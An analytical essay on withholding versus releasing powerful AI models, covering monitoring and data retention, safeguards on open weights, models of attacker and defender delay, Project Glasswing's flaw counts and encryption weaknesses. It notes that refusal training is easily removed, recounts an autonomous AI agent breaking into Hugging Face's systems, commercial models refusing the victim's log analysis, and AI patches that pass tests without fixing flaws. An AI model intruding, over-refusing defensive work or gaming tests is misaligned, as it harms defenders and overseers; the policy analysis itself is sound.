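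A shared scale would have made the June dispute easier to settle, because the two sides could have argued about a particular score. But scores will change over time. Capability gain falls as other models catch up, so a jailbreak that rates high in April could rate low by October even if nobody has fixed it. Discoverability can rise within hours if somebody posts the technique. The model's developer also benefits from a low score, so the scale will be more credible if outsiders do some of the scoring.

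### Keeping records

A classifier that sees one conversation at a time can miss an attack spread over many. To find such attacks, a provider has to store what people write. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began storing all traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from people who use the models through another company's cloud service. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* notes that this overrode existing contracts in which Anthropic had agreed to keep no data.

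This is a serious drawback for a law firm or a hospital, whose requests may contain other people's secrets. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned customers that safety monitoring and potential government visibility had become "adjacent concepts". Anthropic has promised to report misuse to American officials. Storing conversations also allows a court to demand them and gives hackers a reason to steal them.

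Anthropic replies that it won't use the data to train models or for anything else unrelated to safety, that it logs every time an employee looks at the data, and that it deletes almost all of it after 30 days. These are good rules, but customers mostly have to take the company's word that it follows them. Shevlane thought providers could monitor use while preserving privacy, but listed user privacy as an open question. It would help to have outside auditors check the access logs, and to keep records longest only for the abilities that could do the most damage. Anthropic already limits the retention rule to its most capable models, so a customer who can't accept it can use an older one.

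### What survives when the weights are public

Nearly all of these controls depend on users reaching the model through its provider. In its July 2026 comparison of open and closed models, AISI found that its tests of recent open-weight models were "largely unimpeded by safeguards". The only common safeguard that remains in the weights is training the model to refuse, and AISI says that people who have the weights can often easily reverse it.

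Some control remains when people use an open model through a hosting company instead of running it themselves. The company can screen requests and ban customers, much as Anthropic does, and a government could require hosts in its territory to do so. Anyone they turn away can look for a less careful host abroad or rent chips and run the model themselves. Such a requirement would still stop some careless or poorly funded attackers, and it would leave researchers free to study the weights.

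Developers can also try to build protection into the model before they publish it. Shevlane's survey from 2022 describes several methods:

- A developer can encrypt the weights so that the model works properly only with a secret key, which can sit in secure hardware. This lets the developer choose who runs the model, so the model is no longer open in the usual sense.
- A developer can add weights that leave the model's performance unchanged but make it fail badly if anyone alters them. This is meant to stop people from training the safeguards away, but it would also stop a hospital from adapting the model to its own records.
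- A developer can train a smaller, simpler model on the original's outputs and publish that instead. The copy hides how the original was built and is harder to retrain for new tasks.

Shevlane called restricting a model on the user's own hardware "an uphill struggle", because a well-motivated attacker who has the model file has unlimited time and works unmonitored. Providers of hosted models fix their filters when a jailbreak appears, but a developer who has published weights has to get the protection right the first time.

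Filtering the training data is more promising in principle. If a developer removes the most dangerous material before training, the model never learns it. An attacker would then have to find that material and teach it to the model, which takes more skill than removing the model's refusals. Filtering should work best where the danger lies in specialised facts, as in parts of virology, and much less well for hacking, which relies heavily on ordinary programming skill.

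The same difficulty may arise in biology. Anthropic asked models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a simple virus used to carry gene therapies. Its Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The models had presumably read a great deal of biology, so this was not a test of filtering. But the result suggests that a dangerous skill can come from general scientific ability, which a developer can't filter out without ruining the model.

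AISI judges that no current approach guarantees safety for open weights, but that several could meaningfully reduce the risk, especially together. A reasonable combination would be to filter the training data, test what capabilities an attacker could restore, and delay publication until the results are in. All three depend on the developer's willingness, and a company that competes on its model's ability has little reason to weaken it. A government can require developers within its reach to take these steps, but it cannot require Moonshot to do so.

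### Who controls the controls

Restricted access gives a few companies a great deal of power over what everyone else may do. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, made this point about Fable 5's hidden restriction. Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while weakening the answers it gave to others doing the same work. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a filter is meant to prevent cyberattacks, which serves the public, or to hinder competitors, which may serve only the company.

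Shevlane anticipated the general objection and gave two replies. One is that publishing a model spreads power less evenly than people assume. Everyone is free to use the model, but nobody gains a say in how others use it, and those who already have authority, data and money may benefit most. Anyone can buy handcuffs, for example, but not everyone has the power to make arrests. Similarly, employees have no power to put their boss under AI surveillance.

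This is a fair correction, though it applies better to surveillance than to other uses. A small company that runs an open model is less dependent on Anthropic, and nobody can cut off its access to the model in an evening.

Shevlane also replies that companies need not make these decisions alone. Governments could set rules on who gets access to which abilities, just as they ban shops from selling alcohol to children, or an independent body could host many developers' models and apply one standard. This answers the objection much better, but it also implies that restricted access needs law or some public authority to be legitimate. Critics got Anthropic to reverse its hidden restriction within a day, but only because the company had disclosed it.

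Law may also be necessary to make the controls effective. An attacker blocked by Fable 5's safeguards can try the provider with the weakest ones, and FAR.AI's results show how much weaker those can be. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already use, so lagging companies can't claim that the technology doesn't exist. Such a rule is well suited to hosted services, because regulators can identify and locate the owner, who has customers to lose.

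Small defenders have a different complaint, that vetting favors large organizations. A large bank has staff who can fill in an application and prove what they do. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program, or the only technician at a rural clinic, may have no employer to vouch for them and no time to apply. The safety margin affects them most, because it blocks the ambiguous security work they do and they lack the credentials to get an exemption.

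Falling back to a weaker model reduces the harm to small defenders who can't use the stronger one. Opus 4.8 could find all the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so these defenders still had a useful tool for repairing ordinary flaws. They would need the stronger model most when they had to find flaws that Opus 4.8 couldn't, before an attacker with a model as strong found them. Providers could help by vetting defenders through organisations that already know them, such as open-source foundations and hospital associations.

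## When withholding a model delays attackers more than defenders

Vetting and filters keep a strong model away from a technician at a rural clinic as well as from criminals. If the criminals can get an equivalent model elsewhere and the technician can't, the restriction mainly holds back the technician. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) formalizes this worry mathematically. It assumes that withholding a model delays only people who can't get the same ability another way, so the value of withholding depends on who those people are.

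In July 2026, staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by an autonomous AI agent that had broken into its systems. According to Commey, the commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines. OpenAI later identified one of its internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards, as the main source of the intrusion. The safeguards on commercial models had therefore hindered the victim but not the intruder. This was a single incident, and nobody has said how long the refusals delayed the analysis.

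### Who has another route

Commey divides the people who might use a powerful AI model into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through a middleman or switch to a comparable foreign model. Opportunistic attackers have little money or skill and use whatever is easy to get. Scattered defenders are the many maintainers and organisations that protect their own software. They matter partly because they know code, languages and local systems that one central team would never cover.

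The developer chooses among four policies:

- Under controlled access, the AI model stays behind the developer's own checks.
- Under a defenders-first policy, selected defenders get the model early, and the developer publishes the weights after a set period.
- With safeguarded open weights, everyone gets the model at once. Skilled users can remove the safeguards, but casual ones may not bother.
- With minimally restricted open weights, legitimate users avoid the friction of safeguards, and so do malicious ones.

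Project Glasswing fits the defenders-first policy only until public release, because Anthropic then released a hosted model rather than open weights.

### What a year's delay does

In Commey's model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant yearly rate. The average wait is 1 divided by the rate, and the chance of having a substitute by time *t* is 1 − e^(−rate × *t*). The baseline rate is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, who wait about 1.05 years on average, and 0.70 for scattered defenders, who wait about 1.43 years. The table compares a year of restriction with immediate open release.

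| Group | Has a substitute after one year of restriction | Would gain access from open release |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39% |
| Scattered defenders | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Almost none | Nearly all |

These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. But whenever a model is equally useful to both sides and sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, open release gives defenders more new access than attackers.

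The rates for independent routes add up, so we can estimate how much a law that blocks one route would help. Suppose the attackers' rate of 0.95 came from distillation (0.40), foreign releases (0.30) and theft (0.25). If a government somehow stopped all distillation, the total would fall to 0.55, and 42% of attackers would have a substitute after a year, rather than 61%. Withholding a model and blocking the other routes to it therefore make each other more effective.

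Restriction delays attackers more than defenders when defenders have better alternatives. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 per year and defenders at 1.5. After a year, open release would give new access to 82% of the attackers but only 22% of the defenders. Defenders might have this advantage if they could easily buy a comparable hosted model whose provider was good at keeping attackers out.

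Open release can help attackers more than defenders even when attackers find substitutes faster. In another example, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 2 and defenders at 0.5, but the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence. Open release reaches only 14% of the attackers and 61% of the defenders, yet it adds slightly more to the attackers' total capability than to the defenders'.

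### Whether defenders finish in time

A defenders-first policy gives the chosen defenders an exclusive head start only if they have their protection in place before both the public release and the point when sophisticated attackers find a substitute. Let *m* be the yearly rate at which defenders finish, *s* the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *w* the length in years of the window before public release.

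The chance that at least one side has got there by the end of the window is 1 − e^(−(*m*+*s*)*w*). Whenever the first arrival comes, the chance that it belongs to the defenders is *m*/(*m*+*s*). The chance of success is the product:

*m*/(*m*+*s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m*+*s*)*w*))

Suppose defenders need six months on average, so *m* is 2, and the window lasts half a year. With Commey's baseline attacker rate of 0.95 a year, the window works about 52% of the time. But attackers may be faster. If they mostly wait for somebody to publish an equivalent model, the lag of four to seven months that AISI measured for hacking is a better guide. The midpoint, 5.5 months, gives a rate of 2.18 a year, and the window then works about 42% of the time.

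| Defenders' average time | Attackers' average wait | 3-month window | 6-month window | 12-month window | No public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12.6 months | 35% | 52% | 64% | 68% |
| 6 months | 5.5 months | 31% | 42% | 47% | 48% |
| 3 months | 5.5 months | 51% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

A longer window soon adds little against fast attackers. Doubling it from six months to twelve raises the chance from 42% to 47%, while doubling defenders' speed raises it to 62%. A developer that wants to help defenders should therefore probably fund engineers to test and install repairs before it considers extending the window.

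Commey recommends tying the public release to milestones, such as tested patches and coverage of open-source software, rather than to a date. That is better because a date can arrive before the work is done. But attackers keep making progress in the meantime, so a developer can keep postponing the release long after defenders have lost their head start.

### What decides the ranking of policies

To rank the four policies, Commey adds up the benefits of wide access, subtracts the harm attackers do, and subtracts a one-time cost for losses that nobody can reverse. In a simplified version, where harm rises in proportion to attackers' access, there can be a threshold above which open release does better than controlled access:

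*s*\* = *r* × θ / (1 − θ)

Here *s*\* is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes, and *r* is the discount rate, which reduces the weight of later years. Commey sets *r* at 0.35, so harm two years away counts about half as much as harm today. θ is how much worse open release would be than control if sophisticated attackers could never find a substitute, divided by all the harm they would do with permanent access.

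If θ is 0.5, open release is better when attackers need less than about three years on average. If θ is 0.9, that threshold falls to four months. If θ is 1 or more, open release is never better, however fast the attackers are, and if θ is below zero, it always is. People who agree about attackers' speed can still disagree about release, because the decision also depends on θ, which reflects their views on casual misuse, the benefits of openness and the harm from irreversible mistakes.

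The full version compares all four policies and lets harm grow disproportionately as attackers pull ahead. With the baseline numbers, the defenders-first policy does best, closely followed by safeguarded open weights. Controlled access comes third and minimally restricted weights last. The best window is 1.72 years, but that is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, so it is no guide to how long a real window should last.

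Commey then varied thirteen inputs together across 2,048 combinations. Safeguarded open weights ranked highest in 43.6% of them, the defenders-first option in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. The next table shows how often controlled access ranked highest when one input was in the lowest or highest quarter of its range.

| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
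|---|---|---|
| Speed at which sophisticated attackers find substitutes, relative to defenders | 25.3% | 12.9% |
| Harm from opportunistic attackers | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Possible losses from a failure of the controlled system | 25.8% | 12.7% |

Opportunistic misuse changes the result far more than attackers' speed does. A decision about release may therefore depend mainly on how many people would attack something only because a capable model had become easy to get, a number that evidence about elite hackers can't provide.

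The percentages depend on which values Commey chose to test, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges were narrower and in 32.3% when they were wider, about the same share as safeguarded open weights. An analyst could therefore make controlled access come out best about four times as often by changing only the ranges.

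The calculation therefore shows only that open release can be better, under conditions that nobody has yet measured. Commey lists six unknowns, including how long each side needs to find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, and how much harm newly enabled attackers would do.

### Where the assumptions matter

Assuming a constant rate simplifies the calculation, but it is probably wrong for attackers waiting for an open-weight model. At a rate of 2.18, about 17% of them would have a substitute within the first month. In practice, they might have nothing until somebody published such a model. If that always took 5.5 months, a six-month window with *m* = 2 would work 60% of the time instead of 42%.

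The same assumption is too generous to defenders. It implies that some of them finish on the first day, although a power company may need months just to test a repair. If every defender needed at least three months, a three-month window would achieve nothing, but the formula gives it a 31% chance against fast attackers.

The calculation also assumes that the two sides' luck is independent, which isn't true for a new open-weight model because attackers and defenders can download it on the same day. Any difference between them would then come mostly from who can run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for Kimi K3, which a state agency can get more easily than a village clinic can. Hosting companies reduce this difference because either side can pay them to run the model.

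The calculation also treats access as all or nothing, but real substitutes are often partial. Kimi K3, for example, was much better at ordinary programming than at writing exploits, so it gave an attacker a substitute for some kinds of work and not others. A developer would therefore have to consider each dangerous ability separately.

Commey also leaves out leaks from the chosen defenders, which could matter a great deal in a large programme. Suppose each of 200 partners had a yearly leak rate of 0.01. Together they would add 2 to the attackers' rate, and the 52% chance in the first example would fall to 37%. Each added partner protects more systems but also gives attackers another target. This is a good reason to keep the model on the developer's servers during the window, because a stolen password would then give the thief temporary access rather than a permanent copy.

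The comparison assumes that controlled access keeps opportunistic misuse at 4% of its open-release level forever. This makes withholding look better than it is, because if a foreign company publishes an equivalent model, opportunistic attackers can download that as well.

### What a head start can achieve

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) are more favourable to early access for defenders. They model a race over each software flaw. Defenders must find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Attackers only need to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work one out from the patch. Because attackers have fewer steps, giving both sides a better AI model hardly helps defenders. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks in the simulation rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while defenders' overall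 welfare barely changed.

Giving Mythos Preview to defenders first brought attacks back down to 0.27. The best period of early access was 24 weeks. Releasing the model to the public immediately and withholding it from everyone both did worse, because neither put defenders ahead of attackers.

The exact length deserves little weight. With one flaw to fix instead of two, the best window was only 12 weeks, and GPT-5.1 estimated the success rates from test scores while playing five expert characters. More importantly, Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers stay one generation behind for the whole window, which rules out the substitutes central to Commey's argument. If an equivalent open model appeared after four months, attackers would catch up well before day 168. The two papers are still compatible, because a lead over attackers is valuable even if outsiders can end it early by releasing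 such a model.

Project Glasswing provides some evidence. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 companies and organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese technology firms that did not. Those with early access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms, and took no longer than before to fix reported flaws.

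Attackers don't seem to have exploited the additional flaws. The number of the Glasswing firms' flaws that they exploited within three months of publication stayed at about 6.5 a month. The share exploited within one month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%, because the firms were publishing many more flaws. The figures are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall in exploitation. Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the fixes, so the study doesn't provide the deployment rate that Commey needs.

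The defenders without access to Mythos Preview included independent researchers, who earn bounties by finding flaws in other companies' products. Those who had specialised in the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies. Part of the fall may be the continuation of an earlier trend. But if Mosk is right, these researchers moved to software whose owners lacked the model, which gave some protection to companies outside the programme.

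### Older arguments about publishing flaws

Security researchers have long had to decide how soon to publish a software flaw. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled a public body that sets a period of secrecy and a software company that decides when to release its patch. In the model, the company typically takes longer than is best for society, so the public body does better by shortening the period to get the patch released sooner.

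This suggests changing Commey's formula, in which the length of the window doesn't affect how fast defenders work. If a three-month deadline made them finish in three months on average instead of six, their chance against fast attackers would be 51%, compared with 42% for a relaxed six-month window. A shorter window would be worse if it only made them release careless patches, although Arora and colleagues found that a longer window doesn't always produce a better patch.

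Project Zero, Google's team that looks for software flaws, adjusts its disclosure deadline according to whether attackers are already using a flaw. It normally gives a company 90 days to fix the flaw and users another 30 to install the patch (Willis, 2025). Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* shortens the 90 days to seven if the flaw is already being exploited. Secrecy protects the public much less in that case, because attackers already know about the flaw.

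The equivalent of Commey's substitution rate is how often two people independently find the same flaw. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, put this rate at 12.7% across several large databases. They had first estimated 15% to 20% a year, and CyberScoop reported that a RAND study had found under 6% in its own sample. Experts disagreed about this rate, which was central to disclosure policy, even before AI could do much of the work of finding flaws.

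AI seems to have made it more common for separate groups to find the same flaw. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Lang, 2026) describes this happening when groups used language models to search for flaws, while the flaw was still secret. In a reply with the same title, Bagnall (2026), a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, guessed that people report perhaps a third of Samba's valid security bugs more than once. The Linux kernel's *Security bugs* guide already limited the delay before publishing a finished fix to seven days, or fourteen in exceptional cases. A newer version of the kernel documentation requires people to treat any bug they found with AI as public, because several researchers often find the same bug on the same day.

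This is a reasonable rule for bugs that widely available models can find. It is less convincing for bugs that only a restricted model can find, since fewer people can repeat the discovery. Bagnall still favors some coordination, because AI also makes it easier to turn a published patch into an attack, so it now matters more that everyone installs the patch at the same time.

### When the comparison with software fails

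Software is a favourable case for openness. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch removes the flaw completely, and that automatic updates distribute it easily. They contrast this with a method, published in 2003, for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key, against which the only complete defence was to stop using master keys. Some viruses are even harder to defend against, because there is no vaccine.

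This difference means a much lower *m* in Commey's formula. If a defence against a new pathogen took five years on average and attackers kept their baseline rate, even an endless window would work only about 17% of the time. Early access alone is therefore a poor defence against a biological threat, though this doesn't favour open release. The case for withholding depends on keeping the number of capable attackers small.

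Shevlane and Dafoe also say that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Absolute beginners may be unable to use a published model, and leading intelligence agencies may not need it. Commey's opportunistic attackers include both beginners and moderately skilled people, so assuming that nearly all of them benefit fully from open release probably overstates the danger today. That assumption will become more accurate as AI agents do more of the skilled work.

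The deepest disagreement is over what should count as a substitute. Commey follows Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, who argue that the risk of an open model must be measured against what people could use instead. Commey therefore includes competitors' future releases in the attackers' rate. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave those out, because if every laboratory publishes on the grounds that another soon will, they all publish and together make that justification true. Shevlane and Dafoe would have each developer choose the rule it wants the whole field to follow.

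That argument is strong when a few companies could agree to hold back, and American laboratories were discussing common limits in late 2026. It is weak once an equivalent model is public. Whoever decides on a release should therefore give full weight to substitutes attackers can already use, and much less weight to a developer's prediction that a competitor will soon publish one.

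## Using the delay to prepare

A company that withholds a model gives others time to prepare, including software maintainers, hospitals, water companies and health agencies. During this period, which Toner calls the adaptation buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, but most attackers can't do it yet. The buffer's value depends on how much protective work people finish before it ends.

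### Two ways to get more time

Slowing the spread of a capability a little makes the buffer longer. Forecasting the capability earlier does too, because preparation can begin once there is good evidence that it is coming, even if no model has it yet. Toner's example of forecasting is the uplift trial, in which a company tests how much its model would help people make a biological weapon.

The two methods add together. If open-weight models lag by five months, and a forecast comes seven months before the first closed model has the ability, defenders get a year to prepare. Slowing the spread for longer would need the cooperation of companies such as Moonshot, which forecasting does not. But people are slower to act on a forecast than on a demonstration, and a vague forecast is little use. A water company can't decide which equipment to replace based on a prediction that AI will get better at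 hacking.

The buffer can also end early. Toner warns that a new technique might suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. Defenders would then have no time to prepare, because attackers would already have the weights.

### Reducing the harm from a capability that has spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) discusses what people should do with the time. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability, which means reducing harm without changing what AI can do or who has it. The paper compares this with climate policy, where governments can cut emissions or adjust to a warmer climate. It also gives the example of road safety in Britain, where pedestrian deaths fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, although people kept driving.

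Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps. A developer creates a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has a wider impact. Most proposals to regulate AI act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three:

- Avoidance makes the dangerous use more difficult or more costly.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed.
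- Remedy limits the damage after an attempt has succeeded.

Their worked examples include cyberterrorism but not a biological attack, though the measures Toner suggests for biosecurity fit the same steps.

| Step | Attack on a water company | Release of a known virus |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous use | A gang uses an open-weight model to break into the control system | A novice follows a model's instructions for making the virus |
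| Avoidance | Countries agree to prosecute one another's attackers | DNA companies screen orders and customers |
| Defence | The company repairs known flaws and shares warnings with other utilities | Hospitals stock protective equipment, and people at risk get vaccines in advance |
| Remedy | Staff switch to backup systems and follow a repair plan | Laboratories detect the outbreak early, and manufacturers rapidly expand production of treatments |

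Modest measures can achieve a lot together. Suppose a newly public model would lead to 100 attacks a year on water companies, of which 10 would succeed at a cost of $50 million each, for an expected loss of $500 million. If avoidance reduces the attempts to 70, defence halves the success rate to 5%, and remedy reduces the cost of each success to $20 million, the expected loss falls by 86% to $70 million, although no single measure would reduce it by more than 60%. Real measures would probably do somewhat worse, because the gangs that give up are likely to be the ones that would have failed anyway.

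The framework is for finding options. Bernardi and colleagues make no claims about how well particular measures work, and they say little about whether people can carry them out in time. The best evidence on that comes from computer security, because defenders have had early access to a model since April 2026 and the company that built it publishes some of the results.

### What Project Glasswing found and what maintainers fixed

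By May 22, six weeks after Project Glasswing began, its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 software flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic published only a total for the partners, because details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. Outsiders therefore can't check the total or tell how many of the flaws the partners have fixed.

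They can learn more about open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. The company keeps a public ledger with a hash for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a string of characters computed from the flaw's description that doesn't reveal what the description says. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches the one in the ledger.

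Anthropic (2026) gave these counts for November 2:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Of the flaws reported, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some of them may be false alarms.

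*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a bleaker count by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, who found 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic's total rose by 11,813 findings between September 8 and November 2, while the number marked fixed rose by 15.

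Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the counts differ because Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report, while the 217 includes only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. The larger number is therefore the better measure of repairs. Even so, about seven in eight of the reported flaws had no known patch.

Part of that backlog is recent. Anthropic added 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 entries after September 8, and its policy normally gives maintainers 90 days. But the earlier stages are also falling behind. On October 8, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported a total of over 29,000 candidates, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. In the next 25 days, the company added almost 9,000 candidates, and outside firms reviewed only about 400 more.

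Anthropic had already written in May that progress was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than by finding them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly. Early access to a better model had made finding flaws much faster, but the later stages still fell to the same people, many of them volunteers.

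OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched in October, lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the findings themselves. They get the information sooner but have to check it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine were still undecided. Cornelißen notes that by then curl had stopped accepting private reports of low and medium severity because of an "avalanche" of them.

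Checking more carefully before reporting seems to help. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI scanning service that tests each finding and attaches evidence a maintainer can reproduce. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He stands to gain from the comparison, and the projects he scanned may have been easier to deal with. But if careful reports can get anywhere near 80% of flaws fixed, Anthropic would do more good by paying for more reviewers than by running more scans.

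Organisations that own their code patch flaws much faster than open-source projects do. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a tool for business customers, they used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this is largely because these companies were repairing their own software, whereas open-source fixes depend on volunteers and a disclosure process.

AI could also write more of the patches, and many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview for that. However, a patch can pass its tests and still leave a way in. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. The models often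 closed only some of the routes, or added fragile checks that passed the tests without fixing the cause. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released much better models since, so AI may now be able to do more of this work. Maintainers who can't tell a good patch from a bad one will still need somebody to check what the AI writes.

### What the record numbers can show

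The rest of the software industry has also been finding flaws at an unprecedented rate. VulnCheck counted 93,450 entries published between January 1 and November 9, 2026, in CVE, the standard public list of software vulnerabilities. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) reported that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any previous full year, according to *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026).

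These figures count the flaws people have found, so a rise doesn't show that software has become less safe, and it could mean that defenders are getting ahead of attackers. Most of the flaws were probably there before, and Microsoft's customers are better off with 1,400 patches than without them.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, Clubic reported. If the share stayed the same while the total doubled, attackers are exploiting about twice as many different flaws as before. For example, 1.4% of 50,000 flaws is 700, and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. Counts of exploited flaws also leave out attacks that nobody has noticed, and flaws published in October have had little time to appear in them.

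VulnCheck credits 442 of the year's CVE entries to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. At the usual rate, attackers would have exploited about six. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in twenty, so the gap is weak evidence that these flaws are less attractive to attackers than most.

Garrity thinks the low number of exploited flaws shows that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number would also be low if the head start had worked, because defenders would have repaired the flaws before attackers got to them. Mosk's comparison of early-access firms with Chinese firms is better evidence because it includes a group without the model. It found more disclosed flaws and no clear rise in attacks.

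The figures 217 and 629 also don't measure the whole project. Cornelißen points out that the ledger leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products, which may be most of the benefit. The figures could also overstate the benefit, because a released patch protects only people who install it, and Anthropic doesn't know how many have. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model, so both have a commercial interest, and an independent estimate of installed repairs would be more useful than either company's figures.

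Defenders can reduce their dependence on patches. Anthropic advises them to make default settings more secure, require a second proof of identity at login, and keep detailed logs, because these measures help no matter which flaw an attacker uses. They are particularly useful while unpatched flaws are accumulating.

### The weaknesses in encryption

In December 2026 AI companies disclosed a danger that no maintainer could patch. Public-key encryption, which protects web browsing, online banking and private messages, relies on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve. A much better method of solving one of these problems would weaken every system built on it. Pimpale (2026) had warned in September, in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, that AI might find such methods.

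On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The companies say the weaknesses don't immediately threaten the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer forms of encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

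*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been discussing the problem privately with the Trump administration since the summer. Google had also told officials of unexpectedly fast progress, though to a lesser extent. None of the three had broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough compute.

Secrecy is easier to justify here than with an ordinary software flaw, because a bank can replace its encryption without knowing how to break the old kind, whereas a maintainer needs the details of a bug to repair it. But without the details, the bank can't tell which systems are most urgent. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and told people to assume the problem affected anything that used RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two widely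 used older methods. Attackers can also learn from even a vague warning that there is something to look for.

Defenders were lucky that a replacement existed. Cryptographers had developed the post-quantum standards because they expected quantum computers to break the old methods, and the same standards now protect against a discovery made with AI. But in many places, installation had barely begun. On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive US government networks, which it is responsible for protecting, to speed up installation immediately.

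| Organisation | Target for completing the move | Time after the December announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | Up to 7 months |
| Google | 2029 | 2 to 3 years |
| US federal government | 2030 | 3 to 4 years |

The two companies had previously planned to finish several years from now. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) gives the dates for Google and the government, and notes that the federal deadline was 2035 until an executive order earlier in the year. Even 2030 may be optimistic for the oldest equipment. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* quotes an NSA estimate that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every national security system.

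Nobody knows how long it will take others to find the same weaknesses. If they lag by months, as open-weight models do in hacking, Anthropic and OpenAI may finish in time, but almost nobody else will. Two laboratories found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third could.

Some of the damage also can't be undone, because new encryption doesn't protect information that was copied before it was installed. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. Suppose a hospital sends records that must stay private for 20 years, somebody copies them on the way, and the encryption fails after five years. The copied records will be readable for the last 15 years, even if the hospital installed new encryption the day after it sent them.

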